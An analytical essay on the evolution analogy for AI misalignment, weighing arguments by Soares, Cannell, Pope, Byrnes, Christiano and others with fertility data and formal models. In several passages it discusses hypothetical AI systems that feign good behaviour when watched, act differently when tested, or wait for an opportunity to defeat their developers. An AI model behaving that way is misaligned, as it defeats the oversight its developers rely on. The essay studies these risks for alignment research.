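Writers who use the human example often move between four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. A search can produce an intelligent system with goals that differ from what the search selected for.
2. Searches that produce intelligent systems usually have this result.
3. Nobody can predict which goals will result.
4. The difference will appear only when the system becomes highly capable or its surroundings change.

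If humans do not pursue fitness, which some critics dispute, then this one example is enough to show that strong selection for a single quantity does not guarantee a mind that aims at it. That refutes the view that a good measure and enough training will automatically produce the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "to some extent" is still appropriate, because the example shows that natural selection can have this result but not whether gradient descent can.

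A single case is much weaker evidence about whether divergence is likely. As an illustration only, let q be the share of such searches that produce divergent goals, and suppose someone initially thinks every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average value of q is then 1/2. Observing one divergent case weights each value in proportion to q, which raises the average to 2/3.

If natural selection differs enough from training that the human case should count as only a fraction w of an observation, the probability of each value is proportional to q^w instead. The average becomes

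(1 + w) / (2 + w).

With w at a quarter, this is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56.

| Weight given to the human case | Average of q | Chance that fewer than half of searches diverge | Chance that more than 90% diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 10% |
| A quarter of an observation | 0.56 | 42% | 12% |
| One full observation | 0.67 | 25% | 19% |

Even a full observation leaves a one-in-four chance that most searches do not diverge, and only a 19% chance that almost all of them do. Neither the starting assumption nor the weight of a quarter comes from data. Someone who starts out thinking that about 10% of searches diverge, as if they had already seen eight that did not, would raise that estimate only to 18% after one full observation. A person who is nearly certain that AI will have the wrong goals must therefore have other reasons. For Yudkowsky and Soares, these are mainly the arguments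 that many goals fit the same training data and that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. Their case rests mostly on these arguments, which need to be judged as claims about training.

The human case gives mixed support to the claim that nobody can predict the resulting goals. An observer who knew how early humans lived could have guessed that they would like sugar, sex and status, which all helped them reproduce, but could hardly have predicted artificial sweeteners or recordings of Bach. The drives stayed close to what selection had favoured, and the surprises came from the ways people found to satisfy them. Humans are also a single outcome, so they cannot show how widely outcomes vary. Other animals seek food and mates too, which suggests that outcomes cluster, although common ancestry explains some of the similarity. Developers might therefore be able to guess the proxies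 an AI system will acquire, and still fail to foresee what a much more capable system would do to pursue them.

Human history fits the claim that divergence appears late, but it does not establish whether greater ability or changed surroundings caused the divergence, because human ability changed the surroundings. In some animals, changed surroundings alone are enough to cause it. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea and now sometimes leads them to street lamps. Developers can look for this kind of failure early by putting a system in unfamiliar situations, as in the maze with blue doors.

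Failures that appear only at high ability are much harder to look for. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to defeat its developers. The developers could stage such an opportunity for a weaker system and train it to decline, but he expects that training to break down in a far more intelligent one. Soares likewise does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He argues by analogy that although chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, it doesn't follow that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness.

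Soares admitted that this makes his view hard to test. He thinks most of the warning evidence he expects is already available, so he expects people who doubt his view now to keep doubting it until it is too late. He said he does not find this convenient. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify those levels and only hoped he would recognise them when he saw them.

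## Did evolution fail to make humans pursue reproductive fitness?

The argument that trained AI will acquire the wrong goals starts from the observation that humans do not aim at inclusive fitness. Some writers reply that evolution did not fail in any way that matters. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) judged evolution by how many copies of human genes exist. On his scale, a typical great ape species scores 1 and humans score more than 10,000. He also argued that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, people should have found ruins of intelligent species that died out that way, but they have found none.

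The missing ruins are weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species has reached a human level of technology, so there may have been no other attempts that could fail. The billions of living people are better evidence. Cannell's explanation for them was that brains cannot calculate fitness directly, so natural selection gave people many overlapping drives that usually lead to children. He thought it didn't matter that these drives fail in many individuals, as long as the species does well.

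He also thought that some people pursue fitness deliberately, such as the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines and legacies, and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes committing crimes to do it. The nobles are a doubtful example, because a man who wants his title to survive needs an heir, not as many descendants as possible. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre accepted the example of the obsessive sperm donors but pointed out that they are rare. Few men are much interested in donating, although it is a very easy way to have more children. Even most rich men with large families could have had far more children by donating.

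### What would a fitness maximizer accept?

Soares argued in a 2022 essay that humans aren't fitness maximizers, using a series of hypothetical offers. One would replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a module that promotes your reproduction more effectively through calculation. If the change would make you seem dull to potential partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse, although someone who aimed at fitness would accept.

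Soares's most extreme offer is to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that promotes your genes as effectively as those atoms can. This would be one of the best offers imaginable to a fitness maximizer, but most people would find it abhorrent. Reluctance to die does not fully explain the refusal. Soares said he would gladly die if the replacement pursued what he would want after full reflection.

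He also asked whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved from bodies with DNA to silicon. This example is weaker than the others. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critic's essay, points out that biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, and that natural selection acts on the unit of heredity. An animal could easily make spare copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not help it reproduce, and human red blood cells discard their DNA. Parents who want to pass on their traits may therefore want something very close to what selection favours, whatever material carries the traits. The objection doesn't affect the other two offers, which people would refuse even if accepting meant leaving more descendants with their traits.

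Soares accepted that people care about children, but he distinguished wanting and loving children from valuing genetic fitness. A parent would probably go on loving a child who gave up its genome, so the love does not depend on the genes, even though it evolved because it helped to spread them. He also accepted that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since natural selection would probably have made any such change already.

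Contraception, the standard example, is a less clear case than these offers. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argued that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, who have to carry small children and feed them into their teens, generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Sotala concluded that people have always weighed children against other things they want. However, limiting births can raise a forager's fitness if the remaining children are more likely to survive. This explanation is much less plausible for wealthy families today, who could raise many more children than they have.

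### What the population figures show

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world population at 8.2 billion that year. There were probably about 10 million people 10,000 years ago, so the population has grown roughly 800-fold in about 400 generations. That requires average growth of only 1.7% per generation, or slightly more than two surviving children per couple. Most of the growth came in the last few centuries, when better food and medicine let more children survive. The total shows that people became very good at staying alive, but almost any goal would give them a reason to do that, so it is poor evidence that they were trying to have as many descendants as possible.

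Birth rates are more informative because they show what people do when they can afford more children. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The global rate fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run without migration, and more than half of all countries are below that.

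A table by the bank MUFG (2026) gives United Nations estimates of births per woman in the 20 largest economies in 2026. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above 2.1, which is roughly the replacement level. India is at 1.93, the United States at 1.62, China at 1.03 and South Korea at 0.76. If South Korea's rate lasted, every 1,000 people would have about 360 children and 130 grandchildren.

The world's fertility rate may already be below replacement. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the United Nations figure for 2026, 2.23, for recent birth registrations and calculated a rate of at most 2.19. The replacement rate is 2.20 after accounting for differences in mortality and sex ratios between countries, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They acknowledged that so small a gap could be a measurement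 error.

Annual fertility rates can also mislead because they drop when women postpone having children, even if those women eventually have as many as their mothers did. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore separate annual rates from the number of children that women born in the same period have over their lifetimes, which determines how large the next generation is. Low fertility also doesn't make a population shrink immediately. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow until the mid-2080s, mainly because past growth has left so many people of childbearing age. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak around 2056.

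Whatever the exact rate, low fertility in rich countries is strong evidence that people do not maximize their descendants. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Someone who aimed at fitness would pay for the third child anyway, much as people now pay for houses and holidays. The conclusion would hold even if fertility were above replacement, since a couple who could raise eight children and choose to have three are still far from the maximum.

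The figures also do not show that natural selection has stopped. Holly Dunsworth's *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable* disputed David Attenborough's claim that humans had stopped it, and selection works on differences in family size. Suppose that two groups start out equally large, one with three children per woman and the other with 1.5, and that the children of each group copy their parents' family size. The first group doubles in size relative to the second every generation, and after four generations, or about a century, it makes up 94% of the total. Some of Cannell's supporters therefore expect low fertility to correct itself.

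Selection might eventually raise fertility, but only if family size passes reliably from parents to children and the gap between groups lasts. Africa is the only region above replacement, at 4.0 births per woman according to the Pew Research Center. However, the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Fertility is trending downward in 219 of 236 countries, and none of these trends is levelling off. High-fertility groups are changing within a generation or two, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Even if selection eventually produced people who wanted much larger families, that would not mean that people today aim at fitness.

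### Which target did people miss?

Natural selection has no goal, so people who assess how successful humans have been must choose their own measure of success. Cannell chose the total number of copies of human genes. TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if they reduce the total.

For example, suppose that couples without a certain gene have 2.0 − 0.4p surviving children and carriers have 2.2 − 0.4p, where p is the share of the population that carries the gene. Carriers always have 0.2 more, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Before the gene appeared, couples had 2.0 children and the population was stable. Once everyone has it, couples have 1.8 and the population shrinks by 10% each generation. Sotala gives a similar textbook case. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and take over, but a forest of them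 produces less fruit than the bushes did, because each plant uses energy to grow a trunk.

Cannell replied that the exact definition didn't matter, since humans do well on any reasonable measure. But a whole species cannot do well on relative frequency, because the shares of competing versions of a gene always add up to 100%, however many people there are. One person's share can grow only if other people's shrink, so the measure applies to individuals, and most individuals pass up chances to increase their share.

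Sotala thinks it is a mistake to treat fitness as the target of selection, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines a breeder who prefers pale moths and lets more of them reproduce. In his example, copies of the gene for pale colouring multiply 45 times in a generation and copies of the dark version 32.5 times. Those figures are the genes' fitness, but the trait being selected is paleness. In nature, the favoured trait also changes with the environment. Dark moths spread in English cities when soot blackened the surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner.

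On this view, selection favoured traits such as enjoying sex, wanting children and caring for them, and people still have those traits. A 2022 study that Sotala cites found that 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. One commenter replied that the moths' colours did not change at random. Birds ate the moths that were easiest to see, so selection always favoured surviving and reproducing, while the colour that helped kept changing. This seems right, and it makes fitness a reasonable summary of what selection favoured. Sotala's description is compatible with this, since selection favoured care for children because it raised fitness, and both descriptions fit everything that happened in ancestral conditions.

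Fitness also depends on the time span over which it is measured. A couple with six children is ahead of a couple with two after one generation, but behind after two generations if only the second couple has grandchildren. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Pierrick Bourrat argues that selection between groups is a by-product of selection between individuals, and that the two seem separate only when fitness is measured over different periods. If he is right, Cannell cannot appeal to a separate process that selects species and has its own target.

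Over very long timescales, the answer is disputed. Katja Grace suggested in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023) that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans may do extremely well by that standard if they spread through the galaxy. Commenters objected that survival is useful for almost any goal, so surviving would not show that humans valued it for its own sake. Another commenter wrote that if our descendants replaced DNA with some other material, there would be no right answer to whether they had met the original target, because the possible versions of that target never diverged in ancestral conditions.

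| Possible target | Success so far | Do people aim at it? |
|---|---|---|
| More living humans | Very high | Rarely |
| A larger share for one's own genes | Varies, and cannot be high for everyone | Rarely |
| Sex, status and care for children | High | Yes |
| The survival of something human | High so far | Sometimes |

TekhneMakre criticized the habit of looking at what a search produced and then declaring that this had been the target all along. Defining the target this way makes it impossible to find a mismatch between the target and the result. The target should come from what made some genes spread and others disappear, which puts it much closer to the second row than to the first or last.

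### The argument without intentions

During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to agree that humans are not misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the future. He replaced "misaligned" with two terms. An agent is "values-misaligned" with the agent that made it if it pursues its own goals at the expense of its maker's. It is "selection-misaligned" if a process strongly selected for one thing and the resulting agent tries to achieve another, and only this second term can apply to humans and natural selection.

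The next step in the argument is that a trained system need not value the quantity that training selected for, and that the difference can matter in new conditions. This does not assume that evolution has goals. A couple who stay childless do not frustrate any goal of natural selection, but developers do have goals, and the danger to people is that an AI system with different goals could prevent developers from achieving theirs.

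*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much, and so does Sotala, who calls it the weak form of the argument. He rejects a strong form, which holds that human behaviour has become unrecognizable by the standard of what selection favoured, and that people should therefore expect the same of AI. The evidence supports his distinction, since most people still want children and the human population is larger than ever. Humans are a good example of a partial break from what selection favoured, but not of a total one.

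Cannell's and Soares's main claims about humans are therefore compatible. Humans have had very high fitness so far, at least as a species, and very few of them aim at it. Drives that usually lead to children can produce billions of people while conditions allow, whether or not anyone values descendants for their genes. Cannell and Soares disagree about the future. TekhneMakre, who sides with Soares here, expects humans to score very badly on fitness once they have enough power to get what they want. Cannell called this circular because it counts a failure that hasn't happened. The prediction isn't circular, because what people want now is evidence about what they will do, but continuing selection and the variety of human desires make it uncertain.

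Cannell's optimism about AI also depends on there being many systems. A large population can do well even if most of its members have badly mismatched goals, because their differences average out. He accepted that the comparison breaks down if one AI system suddenly takes over the world, which would be like giving a single medieval person magical power over everyone. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of human fitness, and he considered the remaining chance of failure a high risk of doom.

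## Is training a neural network enough like natural selection?

Cannell and Soares disagreed about how well humans have done by evolution's standard. Whoever is right, the human case bears on AI only if training gives rise to goals in roughly the way natural selection did. Several critics accept that both processes search by small steps but think training more closely resembles engineering, a child's upbringing or animal breeding.

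### Who designs the learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is about how people will build AGI, not what it will want. In his definition of the analogy, an automated search finds the AGI, does most of the design work, and can stop once the AGI is running. He expected at least one of these conditions to fail. He preferred to compare training to a person's learning after birth, with engineers in the place of natural selection.

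Part of Byrnes's evidence is historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not run an automated search over thousands of flying machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm themselves, apart from a few adjustable settings. Byrnes thought this was because an automated search has to run its candidates an enormous number of times, so it suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for anyone to write. A program that recognises objects in photographs fits that description, since it can run thousands of times a second and must contain a great deal of detail about things such as the shapes of trucks. A learning algorithm does not, since it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and depends on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

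The length of each attempt also makes a close imitation of evolution impractical. Byrnes thought that if every candidate had to learn about the world from nothing, one attempt would take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. If an attempt took a month and showed only whether the new version was better than the last, five years would produce 60 yes-or-no answers. That is enough to tune some settings but far too few to invent a learning algorithm. The programmers would examine each result and change the design themselves rather than wait for the search.

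He also expected an algorithm found by search to run slower than it could, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Neural networks mostly multiply grids of numbers. A network that needs to sort a list has to build a sorting method out of multiplications, although the chip can compare two numbers directly. Current systems avoid some of this slowdown by writing ordinary programs and running them.

GPT-3 was the hardest case for Byrnes. Its training had produced a network that knew a great deal and could work out some things from the text in front of it. He excluded it mainly because it could take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so it could not keep building up knowledge unless its developers trained it further. People learn continuously, so what someone figures out in the first five minutes of working on a problem changes how they think in the next five.

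Byrnes accepted that a network might one day start with wide knowledge and keep extending it on its own indefinitely, but he doubted it for two reasons. Whatever the learning task, a network does better if it already knows the answer, so training tends to reward knowing things rather than learning them. Developers would also have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the training algorithm they write and again inside the network, where they would not understand the solution. He said this was probably the weakest point in that part of his argument, and that the evolution analogy might be sound if such a network did lead to AGI.

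Byrnes's exclusion of GPT-3 looks too strong in 2026. The leading AI systems come from the same family, and they meet his three conditions fairly well because gradient descent sets their weights, nobody can explain in detail how the result works, and companies usually leave the weights alone while customers use the system. These systems can reason at length and finish programming tasks that take skilled people hours, and the outer algorithm plays no part while they do so. On the other hand, people still write the training algorithms, as Byrnes predicted, and the ability he found missing is close to continual learning on the job, which Kokotajlo counted among the limits of current methods. Byrnes also wrote that if GPT-3's successors did reach AGI, it would be because developers kept training them during use. Nobody can check that prediction until AGI exists.

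A system can meet all three conditions without acquiring goals in the way humans did, because gradient descent changes the network directly rather than through a genome. In his own comparison, Byrnes saw very difficult inner alignment problems on both routes and had no idea which would make it easier to build a safe AGI.

### Does a species or a child show how goals form?

Quintin Pope applied Byrnes's comparison to goals in 2022. He argued that natural selection acted on the genome, not directly on what people want. The genome determines how a brain learns and which experiences are rewarding, and each person's values then form through experience. Anyone who knew how a person learns, their reward circuits and everything that had happened to them could predict their values without knowing anything about evolution. He concluded that training an AI system is more like raising one person than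 producing a species.

There is also far more evidence about how individuals form values than about how humans evolved. Billions of people are forming values now, and researchers can study them, while humans evolved once, under conditions that biologists can only partly reconstruct. Pope roughly estimated that human learning should get 60% of the weight in predicting how training shapes goals and evolution 4%, with the rest going to other evidence, including experiments on neural networks. He later moved much of the weight to those experiments.

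Pope also thought that evolution could not have made humans aim at fitness. Selection can only favour differences that exist, and since early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, none of them valued it more than others. If Pope is right, humans were almost certain not to aim at fitness, so the fact that they don't is weak evidence about learners that can understand the intended goal.

Pope did not claim that people end up wanting reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member. They came to love that person through rewarding experiences, but now they value the person, not just the reward. Pope still found the pattern reassuring, because people's values resemble the experiences that shaped them. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to get rid of dogs.

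One reader asked Pope what the target of human learning was supposed to be. If the target is whatever people end up valuing, learning succeeds by definition. Human learning is therefore good evidence that values follow rewarded experience, but weaker evidence that values match what whoever chooses the rewards intended. Parents and schools achieve only some of what they intend for children.

A thought experiment from the same debate keeps Pope's comparison but still has a surprising outcome. In it, an engineer designs humans 100,000 years ago, intending them to leave as many descendants as possible. She gives them a powerful way of learning, rewards them for eating sweet food and exploring, and makes injuries hurt. She tests them on the savannah, adjusts the design and then leaves them alone. When she returns today, she finds soft drinks, astrology, people exploring imaginary worlds on a screen,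 and people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. She chose every drive for a sensible reason but did not foresee what people would do once they could change their surroundings. Developers who choose rewards for an AI system could make the same mistake, particularly if they also left it alone for a long time.

### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope's 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is mainly about the human leap in ability, which Soares used as the model for his sharp left turn. Pope argued that the leap had a cause that is absent from AI training.

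In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genes accumulate. Pope assumed that a brain makes at least two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If people pass on just one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. So human abilities took off when people found a way to pass on what they learned, without needing a sudden improvement in their brains.

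The figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess, but even at one part in 100 million, culture would be about 12 times as fast. The comparison assumes that one adjustment to a brain is worth about as much as one round of selection. Pope thought the adjustment was probably worth more.

Pope found no comparable waste in AI development. Companies put most of their computing into one large training run rather than training millions of short-lived systems and deleting what each one learned. Researchers have tried training in two levels, with a fast learner inside a slower search. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner level as on the outer, and later work got about the same results with almost none of the inner computing. Pope wrote that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose rewards make no reference to human goals, give it billions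 of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

Pope still thought AI might improve very quickly, either because AI systems start to do AI research or because they collect their own training data. He expected each to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and thought developers could study early versions of both.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that Pope was applying an unusual standard of evidence, under which people can learn nothing useful about one process from the outcome of another. Pope answered that in most pairs of observations, one reveals nothing useful about the other, and gave the pattern of dust on his pillow as an example of a useless observation. Mowshowitz agreed that the overall degree of similarity doesn't matter. He suspected that Pope had already absorbed the lesson of evolution from other sources and so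 could not see why people kept citing it.

"No evidence" seems too strong. On Pope's account, a slow process produced a much faster one, which then took over. Something similar could happen if AI research depends on human researchers and AI systems begin to replace them. Pope showed that companies do not waste computing as evolution did, but he did not rule out that slow human thinking is holding them back. This has to be measured in AI companies, and human prehistory cannot settle it.

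Pope's objection to the evidence about goals is also only partly convincing. He pointed out that modern humans form their values in the modern world, rather than being ancient humans placed in a new environment, so the two populations resemble two separate training runs on different data. That is true of someone who grows up with ice cream. But people who were already adults in 1960, when the United States approved the first contraceptive pill, had formed their desires without it, and many of them began to take it. The pill could weaken the link between sex and children without any change in their desires.

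### Breeders and animals

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, thought animal breeding was a better analogy for training than natural selection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, he called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" because people can deliberately shape training, as breeders do with animals.

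Christiano imagined breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from the people in charge. He thought the resulting people would quite likely be both across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Yudkowsky expects the failure to come with one great jump in intelligence. Christiano saw no need for such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises.

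*Risks from Learned Optimization* had already explained why selecting by behaviour does not fix a system's goals, and a breeder has the same problem. Breeders predict the result of one generation with the formula

R = h² × S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation. Suppose dogs average 50 on a score for friendliness to strangers, and the breeder chooses parents that average 60. If h² is 0.3, the puppies will average 53. The equation covers only the trait the breeder scores, and other traits can change in any way that still allows a high score. For example, tigers' prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so natural selection for being hard to see produced an animal that looks bright orange to humans.

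A breeder would also give the same score to a dog that likes strangers and a dog that behaves well only when the breeder is watching. Dogs have little ability to fake good behavior in this way, but an AI system that understands its training might be able to. Christiano agreed that this is a danger. He wrote that a capable enough system could have any of a very wide range of motives and still do well in training, because doing well would preserve its influence.

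Dogs are an encouraging example up to a point. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay that answers Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how dogs have changed over ten thousand years with people. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But the essay also imagines dogs with superhuman intelligence, which might replace humans with more devoted owners. That would be terrible for people even though the dogs' affection was real. The essay replies that breeders would have plenty of time to improve the dogs' goals before they became that intelligent, which is again Christiano's assumption of gradual progress.

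### Selection and gradient descent, point by point

The three rival comparisons are all meant to explain gradient descent. Engineering can be ruled out because writing code is not a search like gradient descent.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning in one lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, under a billion bytes | The genome | More than 10^14 connections between neurons | Every weight, often hundreds of billions |
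| Feedback | Survival and reproduction over a whole life | The breeder's choice, once a generation | Rewards and surprises, every moment | Measured error on every example |
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | Partly parents and society | The developers |
| Who decides what to reward | Nobody | The breeder | The genome, through fixed circuits | The developers |
| Checking and correcting | None | Inspect the animals and breed again | Parents can watch and correct | Developers can test copies, look partly inside and retrain |
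| Does the learner understand the intended goal? | No | No | Often, once it has language | Often, after training on human text |

Human learning resembles gradient descent in what it changes and in how much feedback it gets. Breeding is more like gradient descent than human learning is in that someone controls the rewards. The essay on breeding points out that human brains often reward cruelty and cheating and that parents cannot switch those rewards off, whereas AI developers can choose what to reward. Natural selection is the least similar to gradient descent in every row of the table.

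How much each difference matters depends on the reason for expecting wrong goals. Each byte of the genome has to account for at least 100,000 connections in the brain, so the genome cannot store a detailed goal. Natural selection can only build circuits that usually lead a learning brain to develop useful wants. Gradient descent does not have this limit, because it directly changes the weights in which a goal would be stored. But it still adjusts them according to behaviour. In the maze with red doors, an agent that seeks doors behaves the same as one that seeks red things, so training does not favour either, however much control it has over the weights.

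Gradient descent also gets much more out of each trial, because it calculates which way to move. A random change to a network with N weights points in the most useful direction by only about 1/√N of its length. For the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1 part in 640,000. Defenders of the analogy reply that selection follows a slope too. A standard approximation in genetics says that the average value of a trait, z, changes in each generation by

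V × ∂(ln W)/∂z,

where W is average fitness and V is the heritable variation in the trait. Gradient descent changes a weight by −η × ∂L/∂w. Each formula multiplies a slope by a step size, so for small steps the two searches differ more in efficiency than in direction. The parallel needs strong simplifying assumptions, and critics doubt that much of it survives in real organisms and networks. In any case, a more efficient search removes visible mistakes sooner and does nothing about mistakes that never show up in training.

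Developers can correct some wrong goals through their choice of training data. If an agent in a maze has learned to seek red things when it should seek doors, they can add blue doors, so that the agent fails and training corrects it. Natural selection could not adapt early humans to contraception in this way, because they lived before it existed. Developers can also run a thousand copies of one system in different situations and retrain it if any of them misbehave. These methods work for situations that someone thought to include, provided that the system doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

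Given the last row of the table, Pope's explanation of the human case is a weak guide to AI, as he intended. A current language model can define inclusive fitness and describe fairly well what people want from an assistant. But the essay on breeding concedes that understanding a goal does not guarantee adopting it, and Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that training teaches accurate beliefs more reliably than good motives. Training therefore still has to give a system that understands the intended goal the motive to pursue it.

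Some critics ask whether anyone has ever used the analogy to predict anything about neural networks except disaster. Defenders reply that networks trained on a new task often lose abilities they no longer use, as species lose useless organs. They also note that bacteria that resist antibiotics usually do worse than ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics, and that networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs usually do worse on normal ones. The critics answer that people noticed these parallels only after seeing the behaviour in networks, whereas researchers have used ideas from the brain to build new networks, including image-recognition networks modelled on the visual system. The parallels do show that training and natural selection have something in common, but none of them concerns goals.

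### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Many of the book's critics attacked its use of evolution.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) concluded that "you do get what you train for." They compared natural selection to someone who adjusts a program that trains networks but never touches the networks themselves. It would be hard to predict what the networks will be like from that person's objective. Someone who trains a network directly, and knows the data and the objective, should be able to predict much more. For the same reason, they thought that human learning was the closer parallel. For example, a child who grows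 up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage, replied that the claim fails for extramarital sex. Many societies have condemned it, and people raised in them have it anyway. Both examples seem right. Upbringing is good at convincing people that something is wrong, but much less reliable at stopping them from doing it when they have a strong drive to. An AI system may have fewer drives that oppose its training, but developers also reward it for finishing tasks and pleasing users, and either could conflict with what the developers say they want.

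The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a longer list of differences in his review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He calls evolution a fine "intuition pump" but not a decisive argument unless one deals with how it differs from reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, answered each of his five points.

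| Difference that Bentham's Bulldog sees | Reply from Harms |
|---|---|
| Developers aim for good behaviour in new situations and train for it. Evolution did not try to stop people using birth control. | This is a real advantage, but developers cannot train for technologies nobody has invented, and companies are not making much use of it. |
| Evolution gave humans drives such as liking sex. Training optimizes AI systems directly for an aim. | AI systems have drives too, such as refusing to reproduce song lyrics. Politeness and telling people what they want to hear also went along with good behaviour in training. |
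| Evolution keeps whatever helps immediately, whereas training follows a plan. | Neither evolution nor reinforcement learning makes plans. The people in charge do, and that helps. |
| Evolution selected for fitness, not for organisms that care about fitness. | Reinforcement learning likewise selects for behaviour, not for what the system believes. |
| Trained systems rarely slip up in training. Animals often fail to maximize fitness even in their usual surroundings. | Animals live in much messier surroundings. A high score in training may still not be what people want. |

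The first difference matters most, and Harms accepted it in principle. His test case was a human mind copied into a computer, which then edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it to decide how to treat such a being, just as nothing prepared our ancestors for condoms. This shows that models will still face unfamiliar situations, but not that the results will be disastrous. A system that cares about people might handle an unfamiliar being badly and still not want to harm anyone.

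Harms reported that Bentham's Bulldog told him in conversation that the fourth point meant people check sceptically whether the system is really aligned, as a breeder would. That is Christiano's comparison, and Harms conceded its main element, that there is an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt. Harms also pointed out that one of the book's arguments does not mention evolution. In that argument, an AI system that learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or the owner's approval, and its training would have rewarded each equally.

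The evolution analogy affects only one stage of Bentham's Bulldog's overall estimate. He gave superintelligence a 90% chance of being built, then a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align it, a 30% chance that better methods would fail too, a 40% chance that people would not shut it down after a warning, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. If Harms persuaded him to double the chance that ordinary training fails, the product would be 5.2%, provided the other figures stayed the same. Harms thought they should change too, because some of the methods meant to correct a badly trained system are more of the same training, and so are more likely to fail if ordinary training fails.

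The philosopher William MacAskill raised similar objections in his review. He wrote that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to make creatures that maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can test systems in varied and deliberately difficult situations, shape each mind more finely, and use tools that show part of what happens inside it. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly favored. In the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he also said he expects people to make a mess of the future even if alignment goes well.

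One defence of the book is that MacAskill was answering a broader claim than the analogy supports. On this defence, evolution shows only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated, even within a single training run. The prediction of disaster needs the further premises that some of these complications are hard to find or fix, and that some appear only after a system has thought about its own goals or built new AI systems. Other readers doubt that the book separates a single run from the whole process of development this carefully. If it does, the analogy is easier to defend but supports much less of the conclusion. The differences MacAskill points out between evolution and AI training then count against the further premises, since developers find and fix complications by testing and retraining.

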